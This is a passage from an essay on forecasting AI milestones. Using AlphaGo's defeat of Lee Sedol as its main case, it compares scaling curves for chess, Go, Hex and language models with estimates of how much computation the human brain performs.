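| 6. Difficulty judged from people or the size of the game | Weak. It mainly fits Hut's forecast. | Yes, by measuring how programs improved. |
| 7. Pass-or-fail measures | Very weak. Programs had public ranks. | Yes, but forecasters already had gradual measures. |

The first two causes are hard to separate, because DeepMind paid the people who combined the methods. Evidence from smaller teams suggests that investment mattered more, since Zen reportedly used neural networks too and had gained only one rank.

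Better arithmetic in 2014 could have moved a forecast of 2024 to somewhere between 2017 and 2021. To get closer to March 2016 with any confidence, a forecaster would also have had to expect that a company would take up Go within about a year and find a method that worked much better than existing ones.

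## Could the date have been calculated from how methods improve with more computation?

A scaling curve is the measured relation between the computation given to a method and the performance it reaches. A forecaster who has such a curve for a game, and knows how fast computers are improving, can turn a gap in playing strength into a date:

years to wait = rating gap / (points per doubling × doublings per year)

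This calculation gives roughly the right year for Deep Blue's victory in chess, but for Go, the curves that existed before AlphaGo would have given dates well after 2016.

### Chess, where the calculation worked

In the 1970s Ken Thompson measured the effect of search depth by playing versions of his chess program BELLE against one another. The versions differed only in how many levels ahead they looked, where a level is one move by one player. Grace reports that each extra level added about 200 rating points in the range from 1,400 to 2,000. David Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn later estimated that a program must run six times as fast to search one level deeper. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling of speed added about 77 points.

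The best chess programs had a rating of about 2,000 in 1980, and Kasparov's rating in the mid-1980s was a little over 2,700. If computer speed doubled every 18 months, programs would gain about 52 points a year and catch him around 1994. If it doubled every two years, they would gain 39 points a year and catch him in 1998. Deep Blue beat him in May 1997, between those two dates.

In 1986 Levy extrapolated the ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and got 1994 as one of the dates. In HuffPost UK he recalls publishing an article that named 1997 as the first year a program would win a match against a reigning world champion, though he doesn't explain there how he chose the year. He had followed the programs closely for a long time, partly because he had money at stake. In 1968 he bet £500, more than half a year's salary, that no computer would beat him in a chess match within ten years. He won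 that bet and another covering the next five years.

After Deep Blue's victory, Levy (1997) compared two decades of predictions with two kinds of extrapolation, one based on positions examined per second and the other on rating points gained per year. The two extrapolations agree as long as computer speed doubles at a steady rate and each doubling adds the same number of rating points.

The ratings of chess programs rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, with no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in the figures that AI Impacts used. Those figures come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs from thousands of games on standard hardware. The top rating on that list rose by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007, according to Grace, and a 1994 estimate put the gain since 1960 at about 40 points a year.

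This rise was steady even though extra speed was becoming less valuable. Ken Thompson had already found that each extra level of search added less once BELLE passed 2,000 points, and Newborn later found the same. Levy and Newborn still defended 200 points per level, because the best programs had gained about that much for every level that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace objects that this would mean better software contributed almost nothing over those eleven years. More likely, each level was worth less than 200 points by then and better software made up the difference.

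Deep Blue's builders relied more heavily on speed, and their first predicted date was too early. Around 1990 its predecessor, Deep Thought, had a performance rating of a little over 2,600 and examined 750,000 positions a second. The team expected a successor in 1992 to examine about a billion a second, and thought this change alone might make it stronger than Kasparov. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) report in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that the team planned on a gain of 200 rating points for every tenfold increase in speed.

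The machine that beat Kasparov came five years later than that and examined 200 million positions a second, about 270 times as many as Deep Thought. By the team's rule, it should have had a rating of nearly 3,100 against Kasparov's 2,800 and scored five points out of six, but it scored three and a half. Six games are too few to prove that the returns from extra speed had fallen, but the team had turned to improving the machine's chess knowledge before the match. Its speed had doubled since the previous year, which deepened its search by only a fraction of a level.

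Returns kept falling after that. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) estimated that a doubling was worth about 30 points, down from 50 a decade earlier.

The forecast for chess worked because programs improved from amateur strength to Kasparov's level using one method, looking ahead through a tree of moves. Hardware and software both improved steadily throughout, so a forecaster didn't have to know how much each contributed.

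### What each doubling added in Go

DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different hardware provide a scaling curve for Go. The next table shows how much stronger AlphaGo played with each increase in GPUs when it had two seconds a move. From the fourth row on, the number of CPUs grew as well.

| GPUs | Doublings | Elo points gained | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 557 | 557 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 | 112 | 112 |
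| 4 to 8 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 to 64 | 3 | 47 | 16 |
| 64 to 112 | 0.8 | 142 | 176 |
| 112 to 176 | 0.7 | 61 | 94 |
| 176 to 280 | 0.7 | 28 | 42 |

The first three doublings, from 1 to 8 GPUs, added an average of 236 points each. The next little over five doublings, from 8 to 280 GPUs, added an average of 54 each. Most of this fall comes from the unusually large effect of the second GPU. Between 2 and 8 GPUs, each doubling added an average of 76 points, so returns fell much more gradually after the second GPU.

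The figures in the middle of the table are erratic, probably because AlphaGo moved from one machine to several at that point. The version with 64 GPUs also explored only 12 lines of play at once, compared with 40 on the single machine, so it may have used its hardware inefficiently.

A cleaner test kept the hardware fixed at 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs and changed only how many lines the program explored at once. Going from 1 to 2 added 190 points, and the next four doublings added 171, 101, 113 and 89, so returns fell here too, but slowly.

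The measurements aren't precise enough to extrapolate far. The 280-GPU version won 81% of its games against the 8-GPU version, with a 95% range of 65% to 91%. That range corresponds to a gain of 21 to 78 points per doubling.

### Brundage's projection for the Lee Sedol match

The day before the first game in Seoul, Brundage extrapolated the relation between GPUs and Elo to estimate how strong AlphaGo would be with more time per move. He extended it from two seconds a move to the rough equivalent of five minutes, which he thought was closer to match conditions. He projected a rating of around 3,500, about Lee's level.

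A short calculation approximately reproduces the result. Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, or just over seven doublings. At 54 points per doubling, that adds about 390 points to the largest version's 3,168, for a total of about 3,560. If the forecaster instead uses the average over all the versions, including the single-GPU one, each doubling adds 121 points and the projection passes 4,000.

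Brundage assumed that returns would stay about the same at higher levels of skill. He acknowledged that they might not, but said that a naive model is often better than none. He also assumed that more time helps as much as more hardware, for which the evidence was weaker. In DeepMind's published lists, AlphaGo had the same rating at two seconds a move as at five. This was true on 8 GPUs and on 176. At 54 points per doubling, the extra three seconds should have added about 70 points.

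In October 2017, DeepMind published a rating of 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. Against an opponent rated 3,500, that rating implies an expected score of 80%, and AlphaGo won four of the five games.

Brundage was therefore right that AlphaGo could reach Lee's level, and his figure was only 239 points too low. But this doesn't confirm his assumption about returns, because the rating of 3,739 was for five seconds a move. The new version had larger and better-trained networks, and ran on 48 chips Google designed for neural networks. The version that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144 on the same list, so AlphaGo had gained nearly 600 points in five months without any extra thinking time. Brundage had expected DeepMind to improve the program as well as give it more time, but he left those improvements out of the projection.

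He also needed data that DeepMind had published only six weeks earlier, so nobody outside the company could have drawn this curve in the summer of 2015.

### How much of past progress computing power explains

Neil Thompson and colleagues studied how closely performance had followed computing power over many years in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They collected records of how well systems performed and how much computation the systems used, then fitted a line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

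Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, or about 73 and 74 points per doubling. In weather prediction, a tenfold increase improved the three-day forecast by a third of a degree. In protein folding, it raised the match between simulated and real molecules by 6.7 points on a scale of 100. At the oil company BP, it raised the drilling success rate by 43 percentage points, although wells became 14 points harder to find each year. In all five fields, steady improvement required exponentially more computation, and computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance.

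In the chess data, which cover programs from 1957 to 2019, computing power grew by 38% a year and ratings by 37.6 points a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, that growth would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points. Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings and that everything else, including better algorithms, explains the remaining 12%.

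That probably overstates hardware's contribution. Programmers improved their algorithms while computers became faster, so fitting a line to ratings and computing power can attribute software gains to hardware. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. Grace found that successive versions of one program, Rybka, differed by about 200 rating points on equivalent hardware. She roughly estimated that hardware accounts for about half of the progress in chess.

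If hardware and software keep improving together as they have in the past, a forecaster can use the 242-point figure without separating the two. But if a company suddenly buys a thousand times as much hardware, extending the same line gives a gain of 726 points, which is too high if better software produced part of the past trend.

A change of method can also reduce the computation a task needs. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. Feng-hsiung Hsu's plan to master Go by brute force required a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. The comparison is crude, because the machines did different kinds of work, but it suggests that AlphaGo's method needed less than a hundredth of the computation in Hsu's plan.

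### Predicting large boards from small ones

A historical record mixes the effects of hardware with those of better software. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) separated them with a controlled experiment on a single method. Jones used AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that can learn other games, to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so Jones could make the game harder just by enlarging the board.

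He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other in about 700 million games. As a fixed reference point, he used a separate program that plays perfectly on these boards and set its Elo rating at zero, so weaker players had negative ratings. Training took about 500 hours of graphics-card time.

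For each board size, Jones took the best rating reached with each amount of training compute. The results had the same shape every time. Ratings stayed flat at first, then rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, and levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part, his fitted formula was:

rating = 510 × log₁₀(FLOP) − 430 × board size − 4,400

On a 9 by 9 board, the rating reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP. Each step up in board size multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. For an 11 by 11 board, which Jones did not test, the formula gives about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, or 49 times as much.

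Jones tested this kind of prediction by fitting the formula to smaller boards and comparing it with the results on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and the error shrank exponentially as he added more small boards. Performance improved smoothly with both computation and board size, though Jones had wondered whether it would jump when a network discovered some key insight. He cautioned that this smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

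In Jones's experiments, a tenfold increase in training compute raised playing strength by about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling, twice as much as Thompson and colleagues found for Go. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Jones varied only training compute and used small boards, while the historical Go data cover many different programs.

Jones also measured how far training compute could replace inference compute. On the 9 by 9 board, a player with ten times as much training could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search during play, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones had expected improvement to take much less computation during play than in training, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He later reasoned that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare for all of them.

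Later work supports parts of the result. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar curves that Neumann and Gros found in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits Jones's data on search during play with a curve that can bend, and reports that the curve accurately predicted ratings for searches larger than those used in the fit.

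### What curve could a forecaster have drawn in 2014?

Jones could predict results on large boards because he already had a method that worked on them. Forecasters in 2014 also had scaling curves for Go, but the curves were for a different kind of program from the one that won in 2016.

Grace had collected several of these curves the year before. In one experiment, the developers of Pachi, a program that used Monte Carlo tree search, varied how many games it could play out before each move. Another experiment did the same with MoGo, one of the best programs of its time, and with a much weaker program. For all three programs, doubling the computation added roughly 100 points, and the gain shrank as the programs grew stronger.

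Suppose a forecaster in 2014 ignored the shrinking gains and assumed 100 points for every doubling of computation. On DeepMind's later scale, the best existing program was about 1,570 points below Lee, so closing the gap would take almost 16 doublings, or about 50,000 times as much computation. The table shows when this would happen under different assumptions, with no improvement in software.

| Computation available to Go programs doubles | With no extra investment | If a company immediately supplies 100 times as much |
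|---|---|---|
| Every year | 2030 | 2023 |
| Every two years | 2045 | 2032 |

Even the earliest of these dates is seven years too late. Better software would make them earlier, but diminishing returns would make them later. If the first doubling added 100 points and each later one added 10% less than the one before, the total gain could never exceed 1,000 points. A forecaster who relied on that curve would have concluded that Monte Carlo tree search would never beat Lee through better hardware alone. That may well have been true, but the forecaster couldn't have used it to predict when a different method would beat him.

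With only two GPUs, AlphaGo was already about 800 points stronger than Crazy Stone. On the older curve, a gain of that size would have required eight doublings of computation, or about 250 times as much.

The first public sign of the new method came in December 2014, when Clark and Storkey published their network's results against GNU Go and Fuego. Based on DeepMind's later ratings for those opponents, the network was approximately at 750 to 800 points, more than 1,100 below Crazy Stone and 2,700 below Lee, though the versions of the opponents may have differed. Within a year, DeepMind's policy network had reached about 1,500 without any search. But a single result in 2014 could not show a trend, and it would have been hard to guess from such a weak player that a similar network would become part of a champion.

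Forecasters could have asked for an experiment that trained networks of several sizes to see whether larger ones played better. DeepMind later did this while building AlphaGo. Without search, a network twice as wide as the smallest one tested was about 220 points stronger. Inside the full program, the advantage almost disappeared because the larger network took more than twice as long to evaluate each position. Measuring the networks alone would therefore have led forecasters to overestimate how much larger ones would help AlphaGo. To get a useful curve, they would have had to combine networks with search, which was the invention whose date they were trying to predict.

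Until someone finds a method that can reach the milestone, forecasters don't know when it will be found or how well it will perform at first. Once a working version exists, the milestone can follow very soon. AlphaGo beat Lee only five months after it beat Fan Hui.

### Returns to computation in language models

Like Jones, companies that build language models now spend computation on both training the models and running them. The models first learn to predict text, which is called pre-training. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. This has produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Longer chains use more inference compute.

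In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, estimated the returns to inference compute and to reinforcement learning from charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model, o1. The charts showed scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. With 100 times as much inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute. A chart for the later model o3 showed a similar rise, from 26% to 88%, over a 10,000-fold increase.

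Ord concluded that computation for reinforcement learning needs to grow by twice as many factors of ten as computation for inference to produce the same improvement. Pre-training had grown about 100-fold between successive generations of OpenAI's GPT models. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, Ord took a 100-fold increase in training to be worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference. That is three factors of ten, and doubling them gives six, so he estimated that reinforcement learning would have to grow about a million-fold to match one GPT generation.

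That last figure depends heavily on how much inference an increase in training can replace. In Jones's Hex experiment, a tenfold increase in training replaced a 15-fold increase in inference, so a 100-fold increase would replace only about a 225-fold increase. If the same rate held for language models, Ord's method would give about 50,000 instead of a million. Neither figure is well established, and a small board game may be a poor guide to language models.

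Ord's argument about the amount of computation required is stronger. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. Ord expected that other companies were not far behind, and that after perhaps one more tenfold increase, reinforcement learning could no longer improve models without a large increase in total computation. Further progress from computation would then depend mostly on inference, which companies would have to pay for every time someone used the model.

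There are good reasons to doubt that these estimates extend far. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to work out the scale from the markings. His detailed estimates of reinforcement-learning returns rely on one mathematics contest and one company's models. Reinforcement learning also teaches models to make productive use of longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of Ord's examples. Ord recognised this effect, but it makes the gains hard to divide between training and inference, just as AlphaGo's gains were hard to divide between its GPUs and the networks that ran on them.

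Ord's estimates also describe the training methods of 2024 and 2025. A better method could start from a higher level or improve faster with more computation, as AlphaGo did compared with Pachi. Language models have continued to improve since Ord wrote, but that doesn't show whether he was wrong about the returns, because companies have also changed their methods and spending.

The date of a milestone also depends on how much is spent on inference. If a model needs 100 times its usual computation to pass a test, a company that wants to set a record may pay for that computation years before ordinary users can afford it. A forecast should therefore state how much computation a system may use for each attempt.

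A laboratory could check Ord's estimates by training one model with several amounts of reinforcement learning, testing each version with several amounts of inference, and publishing a graph of the results with numbers on both axes. Jones did this for Hex with a few hundred hours of computer time.

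## How can one estimate the cognitive work that a domain requires?

In 2014 nobody could draw a scaling curve for the method that later beat Lee Sedol, because it didn't exist yet. But people could already play Go, so a forecaster could have asked how much thinking their skill takes and when computers could supply the same amount. That amount of thinking is the cognitive work of Go. The term has no settled definition and could refer to at least four different quantities.

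### Four measures of the same skill

- The time a skilled person needs for one instance of the task. In the Seoul match each player had two hours, and a game of 150 moves gives each player 75, so a move took about a minute and a half, not counting overtime. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses this kind of time in its "time horizon".
- The practice one person needs to reach a given level. A common round figure for experts is 10,000 hours, or three hours a day for nine years.
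- The study that a community has accumulated over generations. Students of Go don't work out the game for themselves, because they have teachers and books.
- The evolutionary search that produced a brain able to learn Go at all.

These measures give very different estimates. Ten thousand hours is about 375,000 times as long as the minute and a half for one move. A forecaster who looked only at the time per move would have grouped Go with very easy tasks.

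Each measure corresponds to a different part of the work of building an AI system. The time a player takes for one move is comparable to inference compute, and the player's practice to training compute. The community's study adds to training compute if the system has to rediscover what is in the books. Evolution is comparable to the search for a learning method, which in AI is mostly the work of researchers.

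The community's share of the work is the hardest to estimate. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, says that people built up their knowledge of Go from millions of games over thousands of years. If ten million games each took the two players a combined hour of thought, the total would be 10 million hours, or 1,000 times one expert's practice. The real figure must be far higher, though most games taught nobody anything new.

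AlphaGo Zero started with none of this knowledge. After three hours of training it chased captures like a human beginner, and after 19 hours its play showed the fundamentals of territory and influence. Within three days it had found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and some new ones that it eventually played more often. It learned to handle ladders, a type of capture that beginners learn early, only much later in training. The centuries that people spent on Go are therefore a poor guide to how much work a machine needed to do.

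Those centuries hadn't taught people everything about the game either. Leech, in *A ceiling for human expertise*, notes that AlphaGo Zero's network picked the professional's move only about half the time, and infers that top players choose a worse move at least half the time. He concedes that this inference treats a game as a set of independent moves. It also overlooks that two different moves can be equally good. Ratings are better evidence of how much stronger than the best humans a player could be. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, while Brundage put Lee at around 3,500.

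Another approach is to study players' decisions instead of counting their hours. *The aggregate complexity of decisions in the game of Go* (2011) measured how predictable players' choices were at different skill levels, up to world class. Its abstract suggested that AI was nearing a bottleneck and needed more such data on human decisions, but AlphaGo Zero later learned to play Go without any.

### How much computation does a brain perform?

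To convert hours of practice into computation, a forecaster needs to know how much computation the brain does per second. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, gives a simple estimate in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He starts with about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second. He counts each firing as roughly one multiplication and addition, which gives a total of 10^14 to 10^16 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

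Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- Count the operations needed to imitate the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
- Take a part of the nervous system whose function machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.
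- Use the brain's energy supply, together with physical limits on the energy that computation requires, to set an upper bound.
- Infer the brain's computing capacity from how much information its parts can exchange. Carlsmith did not vet these estimates.

Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These figures estimate how much computation would be enough, and a better method might need less. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards lower figures.

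Other estimates are much higher. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, uses a collection by AI Impacts that ranges from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. The highest figure is for simulating the brain's chemistry. The essay *On AI and Compute* argues that forecasters should care about how much useful computation the brain does, not how much it takes to simulate one, so it prefers the lower estimates. This argument doesn't rule out the AI researcher Tim Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s, which is for running the brain's own algorithms. A reply, *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, considers it an open question whether such algorithms would need that much computation.

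### The calculation for Go

With 10,000 hours of practice and Carlsmith's central figure, the total is:

10,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s = 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP

If a 2014 GPU could sustain 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, it would need 2.4 × 10^10 seconds, or about 760 years, to do this much computation. A thousand GPUs would need about nine months. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, including a share of the surrounding equipment, they would cost $5 million.

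The number of hours is also uncertain. A professional who studied eight hours a day for ten years would have practised for 29,000 hours, which triples the total, but only part of the brain works on Go during practice, which lowers it. Both adjustments are small compared with the uncertainty about how much the brain computes, because Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 changes the answer by a factor of 10,000.

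One can compare the total with the computation that Go programs used. DeepMind trained the networks of the first AlphaGo on 50 GPUs for about four weeks, which is 3.8 GPU-years, or 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP at the same assumed speed. Carey puts AlphaGo Zero's computation at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 FLOP/s for a day, so this comes to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, presumably for the 40-day training run.

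In a shorter run, AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours and about 2.5 million games to surpass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The 40-day run used 29 million games and a network twice as deep. If doubling the network's depth doubled the compute per game, the 36 hours took about 7 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Program and stage of training | Training compute, in FLOP | Compared with 3.6 × 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
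| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | About 1.8 × 10^20 | 200 times less |
| AlphaGo Zero, on passing the version that beat Lee | About 7 × 10^21 | 5 times less |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | About 1.6 × 10^23 | 4 to 5 times more |

The human total is therefore within a factor of about five of AlphaGo Zero's, but far above what the first AlphaGo needed to beat a professional. The version that beat Lee probably falls between the first two rows. Silver and colleagues report that it took several months to train.

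Small differences in this table mean little. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's estimates of training compute have a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way at best and 31 at worst. The estimates also cover only the finished system. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers often train a system several times to find good settings and rarely report the computation this takes.

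The computation needed for a given strength also falls as methods improve. By 2020, 19 days of training on at most 28 GPUs had brought KataGo, an open-source Go program, to the strength of Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports a roughly 50-fold reduction in computation. Eric Jang gave a similar figure, 40-fold, in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Even if KataGo's GPUs had run at their full speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s throughout, its training would have used less than 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about an eighth of the human total.

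The human calculation estimates how much computation would be enough for a machine that learned as efficiently as a brain, which is not a fixed property of Go.

### What could a forecaster have concluded in 2014?

A forecaster could have turned this estimate into a date by asking when training runs would become large enough. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the training compute of prominent systems rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. This implies that AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. The 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP estimated for Go is about 67,000 times as much, or 16 doublings.

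Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2016. Before 2010 it had doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. The table starts from AlexNet in September 2012 and shows, for two rates of growth, when a typical training run would have been large enough.

| Brain's rate, in FLOP/s | Computation in 10,000 hours, in FLOP | 2014 GPU-years | Date if training compute doubles every 5.3 months | Date if it doubles every two years |
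|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^20 | 7.6 | 2016 | 2031 |
| 10^15 | 3.6 × 10^22 | 760 | 2019 | 2044 |
| 10^17 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 76,000 | 2022 | 2058 |

With fast growth, all three dates are closer to March 2016 than Rémi Coulom's guess of 2024. But they benefit from hindsight, because many of the systems used to estimate the doubling time are later than 2014. The estimate is also uncertain. It comes from only 20 systems, and the true value could be anywhere from 3.9 to 8.5 months. A forecaster who trusted the longer record would have used a growth rate close to the one in the last column, where even the earliest date is 15 years too late.

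A company could also use more compute than the typical training run by spending more, as DeepMind did. Sevilla and colleagues date a new class of very large training runs from AlphaGo in late 2015. They put these runs at 10 to 100 times the compute of ordinary ones in their abstract, but at 100 to 1,000 times in their conclusion. AlphaGo used about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, some 60 times the 3 × 10^18 that their trend for ordinary runs had reached by early 2016.

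The dates also assume that somebody has a method that learns Go as efficiently as a person does, and the calculation gives no estimate of when one will exist. In 2014 it could still have supported the conclusion that a shortage of hardware was probably no longer a good reason to expect a long wait, at least for any company willing to run a thousand GPUs for nine months. That should have led forecasters to assign somewhat more probability to earlier years. The case would have been weaker for someone who took 10^17 FLOP/s seriously, because the same GPUs would then have needed 76 years.

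The calculation fails badly for chess. Ten thousand hours of practice gives the same 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would have taken a computer running at 10^12 FLOP/s more than 1,100 years. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. It relied on search and on chess knowledge its builders supplied, so it didn't have to learn the game as people do.

The calculation also gives the same estimate of cognitive work for every skill that takes 10,000 hours to learn, including both Go and plumbing.

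### How many games does a machine need?

A person who practised for 10,000 hours at an hour a game would play 10,000 games. AlphaGo Zero needed 2.5 million games, 250 times as many, to surpass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. Researchers say that a learner that needs so many examples has low sample efficiency.

This hardly mattered in Go, because games were quick to play. AlphaGo Zero spent 0.4 seconds on each training move, so a game of 150 moves took a minute. Its 2.5 million games add up to about 42,000 hours of play, only four times the human figure, and DeepMind could run many games at once. A computer can also apply the rules of Go perfectly and determine who has won, whereas a robot learning surgery couldn't practise on 2.5 million patients.

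Carey combined this low sample efficiency with the brain's rate of computation. At an hour each, 2.5 million games would take 285 years of nonstop play, so he asked how much computation it would take to run a brain for about 300 years. He suggested that amount as one possible milestone for general AI, alongside the amounts needed to run a brain for the 18 years of a human childhood and to repeat the evolution of nervous systems.

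At 10^15 FLOP/s, 285 years is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1,300 times what AlphaGo Zero had used when it passed the earlier version. A factor of 60 comes from assuming that games last an hour instead of a minute. The remaining factor of about 22 comes from AlphaGo Zero using much less computation per second of thinking than the brain does on Carlsmith's central estimate. Carey's milestone would have been far too high as a forecast for Go, because it combines the brain's high computation per second with the large number of games the machine needed.

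Carey didn't propose it for Go, and he was unsure whether general AI would need more or less. General skills might need more examples than Go does, but a system could start with some knowledge, as the original AlphaGo did. He thought AlphaGo had needed about a tenth as many games as AlphaGo Zero, but that looks wrong. The passage he quotes describes 1.28 million games (10,000 batches of 128) for one stage of training alone, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reports 30 million for AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, so human knowledge doesn't seem to have reduced the number of games.

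A commenter on *On AI and Compute* questions whether a human lifetime is the right comparison. The commenter likens the work DeepMind's researchers did to design AlphaZero and tune its settings to evolution. In this analogy, only the final run, in which the finished design learns from scratch, resembles a lifetime, so a forecast that counts only practice leaves out most of the work.

### Erdil's case for reasoning from the brain

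Forecasters in 2014 had both a trend in Go playing strength and an estimate of the work involved. A task that AI can't do at all has no such trend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that trends are often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with some competence, but that for other tasks forecasters should start from the brain and the resources it uses.

He supports this with past forecasts that were based on the AI of their time. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules. Shortly afterwards, networks that learn from examples came to dominate the field. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could do, which included none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as answering questions, programming and mathematics.

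Erdil also criticises a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu assumes that language models can affect 20% of tasks and that automation would be profitable in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. On these tasks, cutting labour costs by 30% cuts total costs by 15%, because labour is about half of the total. Productivity on them therefore rises by 17.6%, and 4.6% of that is about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil finds this reasonable for a somewhat better language model, but objects that it leaves out everything else AI will learn to do in those ten years.

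For any cognitive task that people can do, Erdil says that four things together should be enough to build a neural network that does it:

1. 10^15 FLOP/s to run the network.
2. 10^24 FLOP to train it, since a person lives for about a billion seconds by the age of 30.
3. A training algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes that takes much less than 10^45 FLOP to discover by a form of evolutionary search.
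4. As much training data as a person takes in during a lifetime of learning.

The size limit in the third condition comes from the human genome. In his earlier essay, Erdil estimated that the brain stores about 100 terabytes and the genome about 400 megabytes. The genome therefore can't contain what an adult knows. At most, it can describe the brain's layout, how it learns, and some basic instincts. The figure of 10^45 comes from physical limits on how much useful computation could have occurred during evolution.

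In 2025 Erdil thought that developers already met the other three conditions for most tasks. Since AI systems still fell short of people, he inferred that their algorithms were worse. He then estimated the chance that developers would find good enough algorithms by 2030.

He put all the computation spent on AI so far at between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP and expected it to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade. He assumed that the amount needed to find the algorithms was equally likely to fall in any tenfold step between the amount already spent and 10^45. From 10^30 there are 15 such steps, and a thousandfold increase covers three:

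chance by 2030 = 3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

Erdil halved this to 10% in case the model was wrong. He thought the true chance was significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation in training and use.

The result doesn't depend much on the endpoints. Starting from 10^26 gives 3/19, or 16%. Carey cites a range for simulating the evolution of nervous systems that works out to about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Replacing 10^45 with the low end of that range gives 26%, and replacing it with the high end gives 14%.

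It depends far more on treating the computation used for AI as a search for algorithms. Most of that computation trains and tests particular systems, while people find new algorithms partly by thinking. Carey expected human designers to supply most of the algorithm using almost no computation. If he is right, the search could end long before 10^45 FLOP, but the amount of computation used would be a poor predictor of when.

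Erdil's rule would have given mixed results for Go. Programs were already strong amateurs in 2014, so he would have advised using the trend, which pointed to about 2022, six years too late. The brain-based calculation could have given earlier dates, but only for someone who expected training runs to grow much faster than Moore's law. He is more convincing about tasks with no trend, where a forecaster who assumes no progress can be wrong by decades. Even there, the brain is evidence that a task is possible and of roughly what resources would be enough, but not of how soon AI will do it.

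### Moravec's paradox as a correction

The practice calculation gives equal estimates for Go and plumbing because it leaves out what a learner's brain can do before practice begins. An apprentice plumber starts with excellent vision and hand control. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution had refined the senses and movement for up to a billion years, but abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000.

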